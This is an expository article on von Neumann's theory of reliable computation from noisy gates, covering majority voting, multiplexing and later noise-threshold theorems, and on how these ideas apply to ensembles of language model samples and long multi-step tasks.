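# Reliable computation from unreliable components, and what carries over to ensembles of language model samples

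## The problem and the terms it needs

Reliable computation from unreliable components is a field of mathematics and engineering about machines that err less often than their parts. Such machines are needed because even rare errors add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes n steps, each step is independently correct with probability p, and a single wrong step spoils the result. The whole task then succeeds with probability pⁿ. If each step is 99% reliable, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about four times in 100,000.

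In the classic treatment, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann proved that a network of unreliable parts, such as relays or nerve cells, can compute reliably if each part errs rarely enough. The remedy was to copy the unreliable part and take a vote. The same problem now arises with language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text by predicting how it continues. People string together many calls to such a model in one piece of work, and any call can go wrong. Whether copying and voting works for language models depends on how closely a model call resembles a relay.

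### How errors compound

A system with a 1% error rate per step gets about 100 steps into a task, on average, before its first mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about a puzzle that takes over a million moves. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a system with probability p of getting each step right can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. For even odds of success, that means 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%, although the two systems would look nearly alike on a test of single questions. Even odds on a million steps would require an error rate of about 7 in 10 million per step.

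Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that all of this relies on the simplifying assumptions that each step has the same chance of success whatever happened before it, and that mistakes are never corrected.

Errors that happen to cancel each other do little to preserve information. Von Neumann's example is a memory that holds one bit by feeding its output back into its input, with a probability ε of flipping the bit on every cycle. After s cycles the bit is right with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ, which is about 57% when ε is 1% and s is 100. This is higher than the 37% chance of no flips at all, because a second flip undoes the first. But a coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so the memory has lost nearly all the information it held. Von Neumann described the problem as irrelevance more than wrong information, because after enough cycles the output has almost nothing to do with the input.

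The assumption of a constant error rate is less reliable for language models. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that fall, far higher than the model's error rate on the first turn.

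To find out why, the experimenters rewrote the record of earlier turns. With a flawless record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone explains some of the decline. When they planted wrong totals in the record, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and it kept falling as they planted more. Earlier mistakes also made larger models more likely to err, but not "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long-horizon reasoning, reports the same quick decline over long sequences of individually simple steps.

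The evidence from practical work is harder to interpret. The research organisation METR runs AI agents (language models with tools and some freedom to act) on software and research tasks, and compares their success with the time each task takes a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fits those results fairly well. If so, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. The task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time would be about a seventieth of the length at which it succeeds half the time.

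By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton in which every model's risk of failure seemed to fall as the task went on. But a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if each task has a constant risk of failure, because average success levels off at great lengths, where models still succeed only on the easy tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length cannot separate the two explanations, and that repeated runs of the same task can help. In one release of METR's data, repeated runs of five leading models are evidence against a constant or falling risk, but only under assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. In another release, the result depends on the source of the human working times. It is therefore still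 unclear whether the risk rises or falls during a task, or changes at all.

Another, more basic objection to pⁿ concerns what counts as a step. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and some critics have argued that an error rate of 1% per token would make any long text almost certain to go wrong. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) reply that most tokens hardly matter. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended on distant context, and they suggest that the number of decisive tokens grows more slowly than the text. That seems a fair answer to the critics, though they concede that nobody has yet measured the error rates for decisive and ordinary tokens together on one benchmark. The answer does not apply to a running total, where every addition is decisive. For tasks of that kind, pⁿ is a sensible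 starting point, though p may not stay constant.

### Components, faults and votes

A *component* is the unreliable part that an engineer copies, such as a logic gate, a whole computer, one version of a program or one call to a language model. A *fault* occurs when a component gives the wrong output, for example if an adding circuit returns 5 for 2 + 2.

The simplest component to analyse is the *noisy gate*, a logic gate that gives the wrong output with a fixed probability ε each time it operates. An AND gate with ε = 0.01 errs about once in a hundred uses, whatever its inputs and the state of the rest of the machine. Von Neumann thought it much more realistic to let malfunctions depend on one another and on the state of the network, but he adopted the simpler assumption for his proofs. He also noted that ε need never exceed one half, since a gate that is wrong 80% of the time becomes right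 80% of the time if the designer inverts its output. No such correction is possible for a language model answering an open question, because knowing that one answer is wrong does not show which of the others is right.

Faults are *independent* when the failure of one component does not change the probability that another fails. Two independent components that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1% of the time. If both share a faulty power supply, they may fail together nearly 10% of the time, even though each still fails 10% of the time when tested alone.

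The *voter* is the part that compares the copies' outputs and picks one, such as a small circuit with three input wires and one output wire. Under a *majority vote*, it returns the answer that more than half of the copies gave. Under a *plurality vote*, it returns the most frequent answer, even if fewer than half gave it. If five copies answer 42, 42, 17, 40 and 39, there is no majority, and the plurality answer is 42. The two rules always agree for a gate with only two possible outputs and an odd number of copies, but they can differ on open-ended questions, where copies can give many different wrong answers.

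If three independent copies are each right 90% of the time and the voter never errs, all three are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.243, where the factor of 3 is needed because any of the three copies could be the wrong one. The majority is right in both cases, so the vote is right 97.2% of the time. In von Neumann's notation, an error rate of η for each copy becomes 3η² − 2η³ after the vote, which reduces 10% to 2.8%.

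He attached two conditions to that formula: the errors on the three input lines must be independent, and the lines must all carry the same value when nothing has gone wrong. If the three copies always fail on the same occasions, the vote is right 90% of the time, the same as a single copy. Each copy must also be right more than half the time for the vote to help. Three independent copies that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only about 35% of the time, which is worse than using one copy. A real voter is also made of components that can fail. If it gives the opposite of the correct verdict 1% of the time, the 2.8% error rate rises to about 3.7%.

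### Samples, temperature and ensembles

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program running the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the output is complete. A *sample* is one complete output produced this way. Two samples from the same prompt may reach different answers, or reach the same answer through different text.

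*Temperature* (T) is a number that controls how much repeated draws vary. The model gives each possible token a score, and the sampling program divides every score by T before converting the scores into probabilities. This is the same as raising each token's probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at a temperature of 1, they have roughly 91%, 7% and 2% at 0.5, and 52%, 28% and 20% at 2. A temperature of zero means always taking the most likely token, so copies of one model with the same prompt all give the same answer. *Cognitive Cells* (Ferreira, 2026) points out that a hundred such copies are equivalent to one.

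Several recent commercial models no longer let users change the sampling temperature, which much of the research on voting assumes an experimenter can do. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5 returns an error if it sets the temperature to anything but the default. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts a custom value but ignores it, according to Google's documentation page *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. Google had already advised developers in its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* to leave the setting at 1.0, on the grounds that the models' reasoning works best there. Repeated samples at a default of 1.0 still differ, but anyone who wants more variety from these models has to reword the prompt or add another model.

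An *ensemble* is a set of samples that a voter, or some other rule, combines into one result. The samples may come from one model or several. Repeated draws from one model are easy to arrange, but it is doubtful that their errors are independent, because the same trained network produces them all and may make the same mistake in every draw.

### One answer or a long chain

People use ensembles for two purposes, and often quote results about one as if they applied to the other. The first is to answer a single question more reliably by drawing several samples, comparing their final answers, and returning the winner. The second is to complete a long chain of dependent steps without an error.

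Suppose a chain has 100 steps, each right 99% of the time, and 300 model calls are available instead of 100. If the whole chain is run three times, each run is right only 37% of the time, and a majority vote on the final results is right about 30% of the time, which is worse than a single run. (With many more runs, a plurality vote could still find the right result if the wrong ones differed from one another.) If the same model is instead called three times at every step, with a vote before going on, the error rate per step drops from 1% to about 0.03%, and the whole chain is right about 97% of the time for the same number of calls.

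These figures assume independent faults, a perfect voter, a task already divided into steps, and a way to tell whether two answers to a step match. Meyerson and colleagues' puzzle met the last two assumptions. They took the definition of a step as given and counted two outputs as agreeing only if the moves were identical. It is harder to tell whether two paragraphs of legal advice agree than whether two disk moves do.

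Whether redundancy works therefore depends on five conditions: independent faults, a low enough error rate, a reliable voter, answers that can be compared, and a task already broken into known steps. Mathematicians have proved what follows when such conditions hold exactly. Engineers have decades of experience with redundant computers, where the conditions hold only roughly. Experimenters have measured how often supposedly separate programs, and more recently samples from language models, fail together.

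## Von Neumann's proof that noisy parts can compute reliably

The oldest proof in the field does not require a reliable voter, one of the five conditions. In five lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952, published in 1956, von Neumann assumed that every gate in a machine, including those that take the votes, gives the wrong output with the same probability ε. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, points out that repeating a calculation and taking a majority vote is then not enough, because the parts that take the vote are also unreliable. An engineer would have to repeat the vote, then vote on the results, and so on.

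Suppose an engineer has the plan of a network that would work if every gate were perfect, but only has gates that err with probability ε. Can the engineer use these gates to build a different network that does the same job and errs with probability at most δ? Pippenger (1986) notes in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* that if the plan has L gates and the engineer builds it as drawn, the network fails with probability at most Lε. For a thousand gates that each err 0.1% of the time, this bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

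Also, if the answer comes out on a single wire, no design can make it more reliable than the gate that produces it. That gate errs with probability ε however good its inputs are, so with gates that err 1% of the time, the answer will be wrong at least 1% of the time.

Von Neumann gave two constructions that rest on the same small piece of mathematics. Tripling the network keeps the error on a single wire to a few times ε, however long the computation. Multiplexing, which spreads each signal over thousands of wires, reduces the error far below ε.

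### Voting with a voter that errs

Three wires run into a majority gate, and each carries the wrong value with probability η. As in the earlier example with a perfect voter, at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. Call this number Θ. There are now two ways to get a wrong output. Either most of the inputs are wrong and the gate works, which has probability (1 − ε)Θ, or most of the inputs are right and the gate fails, which has probability ε(1 − Θ). (If most of the inputs are wrong and the gate also fails, the two mistakes cancel.) The sum is the error rate after the vote:

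η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Von Neumann's two conditions for a vote, independent errors and inputs that ought to agree, apply here too. A majority gate that does part of the computation itself may not meet the second condition, because its correct inputs can differ. If they are 1, 1 and 0, and either 1 flips, the output flips too, so the gate doesn't correct the error. In such cases von Neumann could only use the bound ε + 3η, the sum of the error probabilities of the gate and its three inputs. With ε and η both at 1%, this bound grows to 4% after one gate, 13% after two and 40% after three.

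When both conditions hold, the output of one vote can be used as an input to another, and repeated voting can lower the error rate. The table below starts with wires that are wrong 20% of the time and applies the formula four times. Each round assumes three new, independent wires with the error rate that the previous round produced.

| Votes taken | Error rate if ε = 0.01 | Error rate if ε = 0.2 |
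|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.112 | 0.262 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.302 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.331 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.354 |

With the better gates, the error rate settles at about 0.0103, barely above the error rate of the last voter. With the worse gates, it keeps rising, to 0.43 after ten votes and 0.48 after twenty, until the output is no better than a coin toss. Even perfect inputs would not help, because the first vote would raise the error rate to 0.2 and it would keep climbing from there.

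An error rate that a vote leaves unchanged is a fixed point of the formula. One half is always a fixed point, because a vote over three coin tosses is another coin toss. Setting η* = η and dividing out that solution leaves a quadratic equation:

(1 − 2ε)η² − (1 − 2ε)η + ε = 0

Its solutions are η = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))). They are real and different from ½ only if 1 − 6ε is positive, so ε must be below 1/6, or about 16.7%. Sun (2025) gets the same limit in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* from the discriminant of the quadratic, without working out the roots.

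The threshold of 1/6 is easier to understand when the wires' error rate is close to one half. If the error rate is ½ − d, then d is each wire's small advantage over a coin toss. A perfect majority vote over three such wires multiplies this advantage by about 3/2, and noise in the voter then multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The advantage grows only if the product of these two factors is greater than 1, and at ε = 1/6 the product is exactly 1.

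Below that limit, the error rate has two stable fixed points. If it starts under one half, repeated votes bring it to the smaller one, roughly ε + 3ε². If it starts above one half, they bring it to the larger one, where almost every wire is wrong. So voting restores whichever value most wires already have, even if that value is wrong. Both fixed points are necessary, because a device that always returned to the same state could not store a bit.

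Gates that vote over more than three inputs can tolerate more noise, and mathematicians later worked out exact limits for several kinds of gate.

### Tripling the network

Repeated voting can preserve a signal, but it does not compute anything. A useful network also needs gates whose inputs may differ, and these gates add errors. Von Neumann therefore alternated computation with voting, so that every input to a computing gate comes directly from a vote.

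He proved that this works by induction on the network's depth μ, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The induction step sets aside the last gate and assumes that the rest of the network already has a noisy version with an error rate of at most η₁ on each output. The construction uses three copies of that version. For each signal the last gate needs, of which there are at most three, a majority gate votes over the copies. The copies share no gates and should agree, so both conditions hold and the formula for η* applies. The last gate then takes the results of the votes as its inputs. These inputs may differ even when there are no errors, so only the pessimistic bound applies, and the final error rate is at most ε plus three times the error rate after a vote.

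If that total is no larger than η₁, the noisy version of the whole network is as good as the version of the smaller one, and the argument can go round again for the next layer. The requirement is:

4ε + 3(1 − 2ε)(3η₁² − 2η₁³) ≤ η₁

The 4ε comes from the four gates that might fail, which are the computing gate and the three voters in front of it. The rest is the chance that a voter works properly but receives two or more bad inputs. With ε = 0.005, an error rate of 3% meets the requirement, because a layer whose inputs have a 3% error rate produces outputs with an error rate below 2.8%. With ε = 0.01, no error rate below one half meets it. The threshold is ε = 0.0073, where only an error rate of 6% meets it. For a final error rate of 2%, the gates may err at most 0.41% of the time.

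This is the part of the lectures that qualifies as a proof. It shows that the error at the network's output stays below a fixed level, however deep the network is. Without correction, errors occurring at a constant rate per step would accumulate with depth and eventually push the output error above that level.

*Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) calls 1/6 the denoising threshold and 0.0073 the computation threshold. Voting can clean up a signal when the error rate is below 1/6, but it does so fast enough to offset the damage done by this particular way of computing only when the rate is below 0.0073. Von Neumann saw no deep meaning in the smaller number and said that an engineer could raise it by voting more than once at each step. But he regarded 1/6 as unavoidable with three-input majority gates, because above it even the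 most favourable vote makes the signal worse.

Von Neumann judged tripling impractical because it needs too many gates. Each extra layer requires three copies of everything before it, so a network of depth μ needs about 3 to the power μ gates. At a depth of 160, which he considered quite ordinary for a calculation, that is about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe by the estimate he used.

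Shannon thought the construction was only of logical importance, and added that it cannot make the result arbitrarily reliable because the error stays at a level set by the gates. In his summary, the number of components needed grows exponentially with the number in the original machine. In von Neumann's lectures, it grows exponentially with depth, which is slightly better because a wide machine can have many components but few layers.

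### Multiplexing

Multiplexing avoids the limit set by the last gate because it changes what counts as an output. Each signal travels on a bundle of N lines. If at least 93% of the lines carry a 1, the bundle counts as a 1, and if at most 7% do, it counts as a 0. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. No single gate produces the whole output any more, so a few failures in the last layer do no harm. (Somebody still has to read the final bundle, and the mathematics takes for granted that the reader can tell 7% from 93%.)

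For the detailed calculation, von Neumann used NAND gates, which output 0 if both inputs are 1 and output 1 otherwise. NAND gates alone can compute any logical function. The physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann had suggested them to him, and he also thanked both men for discussions in 1951 that importantly stimulated his thinking on the whole subject.

The first layer of a multiplexed NAND gate, the *executive stage*, does the computing with N ordinary NAND gates. The first gate takes the first line of each input bundle, the second gate takes the second line of each, and so on, and their N outputs form a new bundle. Suppose a share x of the lines in one bundle and a share y in the other carry a 1, with the stray lines scattered at random. Then a gate receives two 1s with probability xy, so a share of about 1 − xy of the output lines carry a 1.

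If both signals should be 1 and 5% of the lines in each bundle are wrong, then x and y are 0.95. The output should be 0, but 1 − 0.9025, or nearly 10%, of its lines carry a 1, which is roughly the sum of the two input error rates. If both inputs were at the permitted limit of 7%, the output would be 13.5% wrong, which counts as a malfunction. So even with perfect gates, a signal could not pass through many executive stages in a row without a malfunction.

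The *restoring stage* reduces these errors. It splits every line of the bundle in two, shuffles the resulting lines and feeds them in pairs to another N NAND gates. If a share z of the lines carried a 1, a gate receives two 1s with probability z², so about 1 − z² of the output lines carry a 1. When 10% of the lines wrongly carry a 1, about 99% of the output lines carry a 1, because a NAND gate inverts its input. A second identical layer inverts the signal again and leaves 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, of the lines wrongly at 1, down from 10%.

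Von Neumann first described a version that uses majority gates, which restore a bundle without inverting it. A single layer helps most when 21.2% of the lines are wrong, reducing the share of wrong lines to 11.6%. Majority gates push a bundle toward 1 when more than 50% of its lines carry 1, whereas a double layer of NAND gates does so only above 61.8%. The NAND version therefore slightly favours 0, but this doesn't affect a bundle near either of its two proper levels.

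The example so far has assumed perfect gates. Noisy gates add errors at each layer. In von Neumann's model, a layer that would produce a share s of 1s with perfect gates produces s + 2ε(½ − s) on average with noisy ones. With ε = 0.005, if two input bundles should be 1 and each is 5% wrong, the output is 10.2% wrong after the executive stage and 3.5% wrong after restoration. If each is 7% wrong, the figures are 13.9% and 5.2%. In both cases the final bundle has a smaller share of errors than the input bundles, and it can serve as input to the next multiplexed gate.

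As ε rises, this margin shrinks. At ε = 0.0107, inputs that are 7% wrong give an output that is also 7% wrong on average, while inputs that are 5% or 9% wrong come out slightly worse. This explains the scheme's two odd-looking numbers. As the gates get noisier, 7% is the last error level they can maintain, and 0.0107 is the value of ε above which they can't maintain it. Above 0.0107, adding more lines cannot make the chance of a malfunction arbitrarily small.

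### How many lines it takes

Below the limit, reliability depends on the actual share of wrong lines staying close to its average. When ε is 0.005 and the inputs are as bad as the rules allow, that average is 5.2%, and a malfunction occurs if chance pushes the actual share above 7%. Random fluctuations in the share shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of lines, so a thicker bundle stays closer to its average. Von Neumann estimated that the margin between the average and 7% is 0.062√N standard deviations, which is about two for 1,000 lines and 6.2 for 10,000.

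The chance of such a large fluctuation falls extremely fast. The table gives some of his values for a single operation at ε = 0.005. Michael Godfrey of Stanford University, who edited the lectures in 2010, found a mistake in one of the formulas and recalculated the numbers using another formula.

| Lines in a bundle | Chance of malfunction, as first published | Recalculated by the editor |
|---|---|---|
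| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 2.98 × 10⁻² |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.10 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.90 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.20 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.52 × 10⁻²³ |

A bundle of 1,000 lines fails more often than a single gate. Each additional thousand lines makes a malfunction roughly seven times less likely.

To design a machine this way, an engineer first draws the network as if all gates were perfect and counts the gate operations it needs. The engineer divides the acceptable chance of failure by that count to get the acceptable chance of a malfunction per operation, then looks up the bundle size N for that chance in the table. Finally, the engineer replaces every line with a bundle of N lines and every gate with one executive layer and two restoring layers, using 3N gates for each original gate.

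Von Neumann's example is a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each of which operates once every 5 microseconds on average. To run for 8 hours between errors, it must perform about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, so the probability of a malfunction per operation can be at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. He interpolated in his table and got 14,000 lines per bundle. Corrected table values would add only about 300 lines. With three gates for every line, the machine would grow from 2,500 tubes to about 105 million.

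He admitted that this was impractical with the technology of the time. Unlike with tripling, though, the bundle size grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Enlarging the bundles by a quarter, from 14,000 to 17,500 lines, makes the machine about 1,600 times more reliable. He also applied the calculation to the human nervous system, assuming 10¹³ basic parts that each act ten times a second, and one serious error in 10,000 years. The bundles would need 28,000 lines, only twice as many as in the computer with 2,500 tubes.

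The argument for multiplexing is less complete than the one for tripling. Von Neumann calls it a sketch, replaces exact distributions with normal curves, and reports the results of the longest calculation without showing the steps. According to Pippenger, von Neumann gave a heuristic argument that the number of gates need only grow by a logarithmic factor, and Roland Dobrushin and S. I. Ortyukov later proved it.

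### Why the lines need shuffling

The restoring stage cannot reduce errors without the shuffle. Suppose the two halves of a split line went to the same NAND gate. The gate would always receive two equal inputs and would invert them. A bundle with 10% of its lines wrong would come out with 10% wrong, and two layers would return the original bundle plus some new errors. The calculation contains z² only because the errors on the two lines entering each gate are independent.

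Majority gates have the same problem. Each one puts out a single value, which then splits into three lines to keep the bundle at full size. If those three lines went into the same gate in the next layer, that gate would take the majority of three copies of the same value. Von Neumann therefore put a box between the layers to rearrange the lines randomly. In a large bundle, two lines entering the same gate then rarely come from the same gate in the previous layer. The errors are still not perfectly independent, but they get closer to independence as N grows.

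Mixing only among neighbours may not be enough. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (Gács, 2023) describes a long row of cells in which each cell repeatedly takes the majority of its own value and those of its two neighbours, with occasional errors. Sometimes errors produce a run of wrong cells. Inside the run, every cell matches its neighbours, so taking the majority changes nothing. Only the ends of the run move, at random, while new runs appear elsewhere. The row eventually loses what it was supposed to store, however small the error rate.

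Cruikshank and Jacobs (2016) explain in *High-Threshold Low-Overhead Fault-Tolerant Classical Computation* that random wiring is awkward to build. Either every restoring stage needs its own random pattern of wires, or the machine has to be rewired while it is running. Many of the wires would also have to be long, which adds noise.

Von Neumann did not say how to choose a good rearrangement, except that most complicated ones would probably work. Later in the lectures he suggested a fixed one for a simple memory. Each line has a string of binary digits as its label, and moving the last digit to the front gives the line's new position, so line 011 goes to position 101. He presented this as a plausible guess, without proof.

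Cruikshank and Jacobs found a regular pattern that seems to work about as well as a random one. In the simplest case, nine lines form a square of three rows and three columns. Majority gates first vote within each column, so the three lines in a column all agree. They then vote within each row, so every gate receives one line from each of the three columns. Larger bundles use a cube, or a similar arrangement in more dimensions. For 81 lines, they calculated that voting remains useful up to an error rate of about 15%, close to 1/6. With gates that err 1% of the time, such a bundle loses its bit with probability about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per restoring step.

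That is a far smaller bundle than any in the 1952 table. The comparison is not quite fair, because these 81 lines only store a bit, while the table is about computing with NAND gates whose error rate is already half the maximum. But it suggests that the enormous bundles were partly a result of the gates and wiring von Neumann chose, and that the principle itself can work with smaller bundles than his examples use.

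### Von Neumann's own reservations

In the introduction, von Neumann called his treatment of error "unsatisfactory and ad hoc" and said that error ought to have a thermodynamical theory like the one Leo Szilard and Shannon had given to information. His more specific doubts included whether errors are independent and whether the error rate is constant.

One doubt is about machines with feedback, in which a signal can return to a gate it has already passed through. Von Neumann warned that if the shuffling is inadequate, such a machine may store its errors and keep repeating them. His example is a NAND gate whose output feeds back into both inputs. Its output switches between 0 and 1 at every tick of the clock, so it can store one bit by being at 1 on either the even ticks or the odd ones. A single error shifts the pattern, and the gate stays in the wrong pattern until another error shifts it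 back.

A bundle of such gates gives no protection if each line returns to its own gate, because each gate is then a separate memory that decays like the one-bit memory described earlier, however many lines there are. If the lines change places on every round, a gate that has made an error receives inputs from gates that have not, and the bundle can correct the error.

Shuffling breaks up correlations that the wiring creates, but it doesn't help when an outside cause makes many gates fail at once. Suppose that once in a million operations, a dip in the power supply makes a third of the gates in a layer fail together. The chance of a malfunction then cannot fall below one in a million. This rules out the malfunction rates that the table gives for 10,000 lines or more, which assume that gates fail independently.

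He also called the assumption of a constant error rate ε unrealistic. A NAND gate may fail more often when both of its inputs are 1 than when only one is. Error rates may also change with a gate's past, age or surroundings, and are likely to differ from one gate to the next. He did not attempt a better theory, which would require finding the range of conditions in which each part works, then the conditions common to all the parts, before doing the statistics.

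## Later theorems on how much noise is tolerable and what redundancy costs

Von Neumann's two limits for tripling, 0.73% for computing and 1/6 for voting, apply only to his design. He did not show that every other design must also fail at 1/6, or that a better one could work at any noise level below it. Mathematicians later settled both questions for one class of networks and partly settled them for the rest.

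A threshold theorem gives a value of ε below which every Boolean function (one whose inputs and output are all 0s and 1s) has a noisy network that computes it reliably. At or above that value, some functions have no such network, whatever the choice of gates and connections. Evans and Schulman (2003) explain in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* that "reliably" only requires the probability of a correct output to exceed one half by some fixed amount on every input. A network that is wrong 45% of the time qualifies, as long as the error rate doesn't get closer to 50% for larger functions. Oestereich and Galvão (2018) note in *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* that taking a perfect majority vote over repeated runs makes the error fall exponentially with the number of runs.

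The exact thresholds are for *formulas*, networks in which each gate sends its output to only one other gate, so the wiring forms a tree. In a general *circuit*, one gate can feed many others, so an intermediate result needed in two places can be computed once. A formula has to compute it twice from the original inputs. This takes more gates, but it makes the mathematics easier, because the branches that meet at a gate share no gates and their faults are independent.

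Every formula is also a circuit, so circuits can tolerate any noise that formulas can. Impossibility results for formulas do not extend to circuits as easily, but Shutty, Wootters and Hayden (2020), in *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity*, knew of no set of gates for which the noise thresholds for formulas and circuits differ.

### The exact thresholds

The noise threshold for three-input gates is exactly 1/6, as Hajek and Weller (1991) proved in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*. They calculate that von Neumann's suggestion to vote more than once at each step raises his limit from 0.0073 to 0.0947. Repeated voting with ordinary NAND gates could not raise the limit to 1/6, because close to that noise level even endless voting leaves each line wrong nearly half the time, and a NAND gate cannot work with such inputs. If both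 inputs should be 1 and each is wrong 40% of the time, the gate gives the correct 0 only when both are right, which is 36% of the time.

Hajek and Weller replaced it with a three-input gate that reads one copy of the first signal and two copies of the second. When the two copies agree, the gate computes NAND. When they disagree, its outputs are set so that exactly half of all eight input combinations give a 1. If each of the three lines is wrong 40% of the time, the gate's result (before its own noise) is wrong at most 48% of the time. This is only slightly better than chance, but further voting can improve it.

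Voting requires enormous redundancy when the noise is near the limit. With ε = 0.15, repeated votes settle at an error rate of 31%, and the computing gate can raise that to 45%. Getting back below 32% takes 49 rounds of voting. Each vote needs three independent inputs, so this one step uses 3⁴⁹, or about 2 × 10²³, copies of everything before it. The threshold marks how much noise a signal can survive, but a practical machine would need far less noise than that.

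To prove the impossibility half, Hajek and Weller first considered the simpler task of preserving one bit through many layers of gates. They proved that when ε is 1/6 or more, no three-input gate does this better than a majority gate, and even majority gates eventually lose the bit. A formula for a function of many variables faces the same problem, because only three inputs can feed the last gate directly, only nine can feed the layer before it, and so on, so some inputs must pass through many layers. With ε = 0.2, any formula for a function that depends on 10 variables is wrong at least 30% of the time on some input, and for 59,050 variables this rises to at least 43%. Moving just above the threshold therefore has little effect on small calculations, and only large ones become hopeless.

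Evans and Schulman extended the result to gates with any odd number of inputs, k. The threshold is

β_k = 1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k · C(k−1, (k−1)/2))

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 3 this is 1/2 − 2/(3 × 2) = 1/6, or 0.167. For k = 5 it is 1/2 − 8/(5 × 6), or 0.233. The earlier explanation of 1/6 also covers larger gates. A perfect vote over five inputs that are almost coin tosses multiplies their small advantage by 1.875, compared with 1.5 for three, so the gate itself can be noisier before it cancels the gain.

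The threshold for two-input gates, the most common kind, took longer to find. Evans and Pippenger (1998) found a threshold of (3 − √7)/4, about 0.0886, for formulas made of NAND gates, in a paper also called *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*. Their impossibility proof assumed that the inputs to the formula were also noisy. Unger (2007) removed that assumption in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* and showed that adding other two-input gates does not raise the threshold.

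The proof was difficult because a single noisy two-input gate can strengthen a signal even when its error rate is above the threshold. Unger's example is an OR gate that errs 10% of the time. Suppose each input is 0 with probability 85% when the original bit is 0 and 75% when it is 1. The signal is the difference between these probabilities, and the gate increases it from 10 percentage points to 12.8. Unger therefore multiplied the difference by a weight that depends on how strongly the wire is biased toward 0 or 1, and proved that this weighted signal never grows and shrinks toward zero with depth.

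The table compares these thresholds with the best general limit for circuits, which comes from a different argument.

| Inputs per gate | Formulas can be reliable only below | Circuits cannot be reliable at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% |

Nobody has proved whether circuits can compute reliably at noise levels between the two columns. There is also no complete result for gates with four, six or any larger even number of inputs. *On reliable computation by noisy random Boolean formulas* (Mozeika and Saad, 2012) gives a partial result for formulas grown at random from gates that output 1 for exactly half of their possible input combinations. With four inputs per gate, such formulas lose all information when the noise level is above 1/6, so they tolerate no more noise than formulas with three inputs per gate.

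### Why the signal dies out

The limits on circuits come from measuring how much information wires carry. Pippenger's *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise* (1988) introduced the method and gave the first proof that some error rate below one half makes reliable computation impossible, whatever gates are used. The proof fixes every input except one and sets that one by a fair coin toss. The input wire then carries one bit of information about the toss, and a wire whose value is independent of the toss carries none.

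A gate that errs with probability ε behaves exactly like one that, with probability 2ε, discards its result and outputs a fair coin toss. Half of those tosses happen to be right, which is why the error rate is only ε. The toss carries no information about the input, so at most a share 1 − 2ε of the information gets through. A gate with k inputs can offset some of this loss by combining information from k branches, but in a formula it receives at most the sum of what they carry. Each layer therefore multiplies the information by at most k(1 − 2ε). When this factor is 1 or less, extra branches cannot make up for the loss. For three-input gates, the factor falls to 1 at ε = 1/3, which is twice the true threshold.

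Tomás Feder extended Pippenger's result to circuits, and Evans and Schulman later tightened the limit on the share of information a gate passes on to (1 − 2ε)². The square appears because noise multiplies a signal's advantage over a coin toss by 1 − 2ε, and the information in a weak signal is proportional to the square of its advantage. In von Neumann's one-bit memory with ε = 1%, for example, each cycle passes on at most 96% of the information, so at most 1.8% of a bit remains after 100 cycles. By then the memory is right about 57% of the time, which amounts to 1.3% of a bit.

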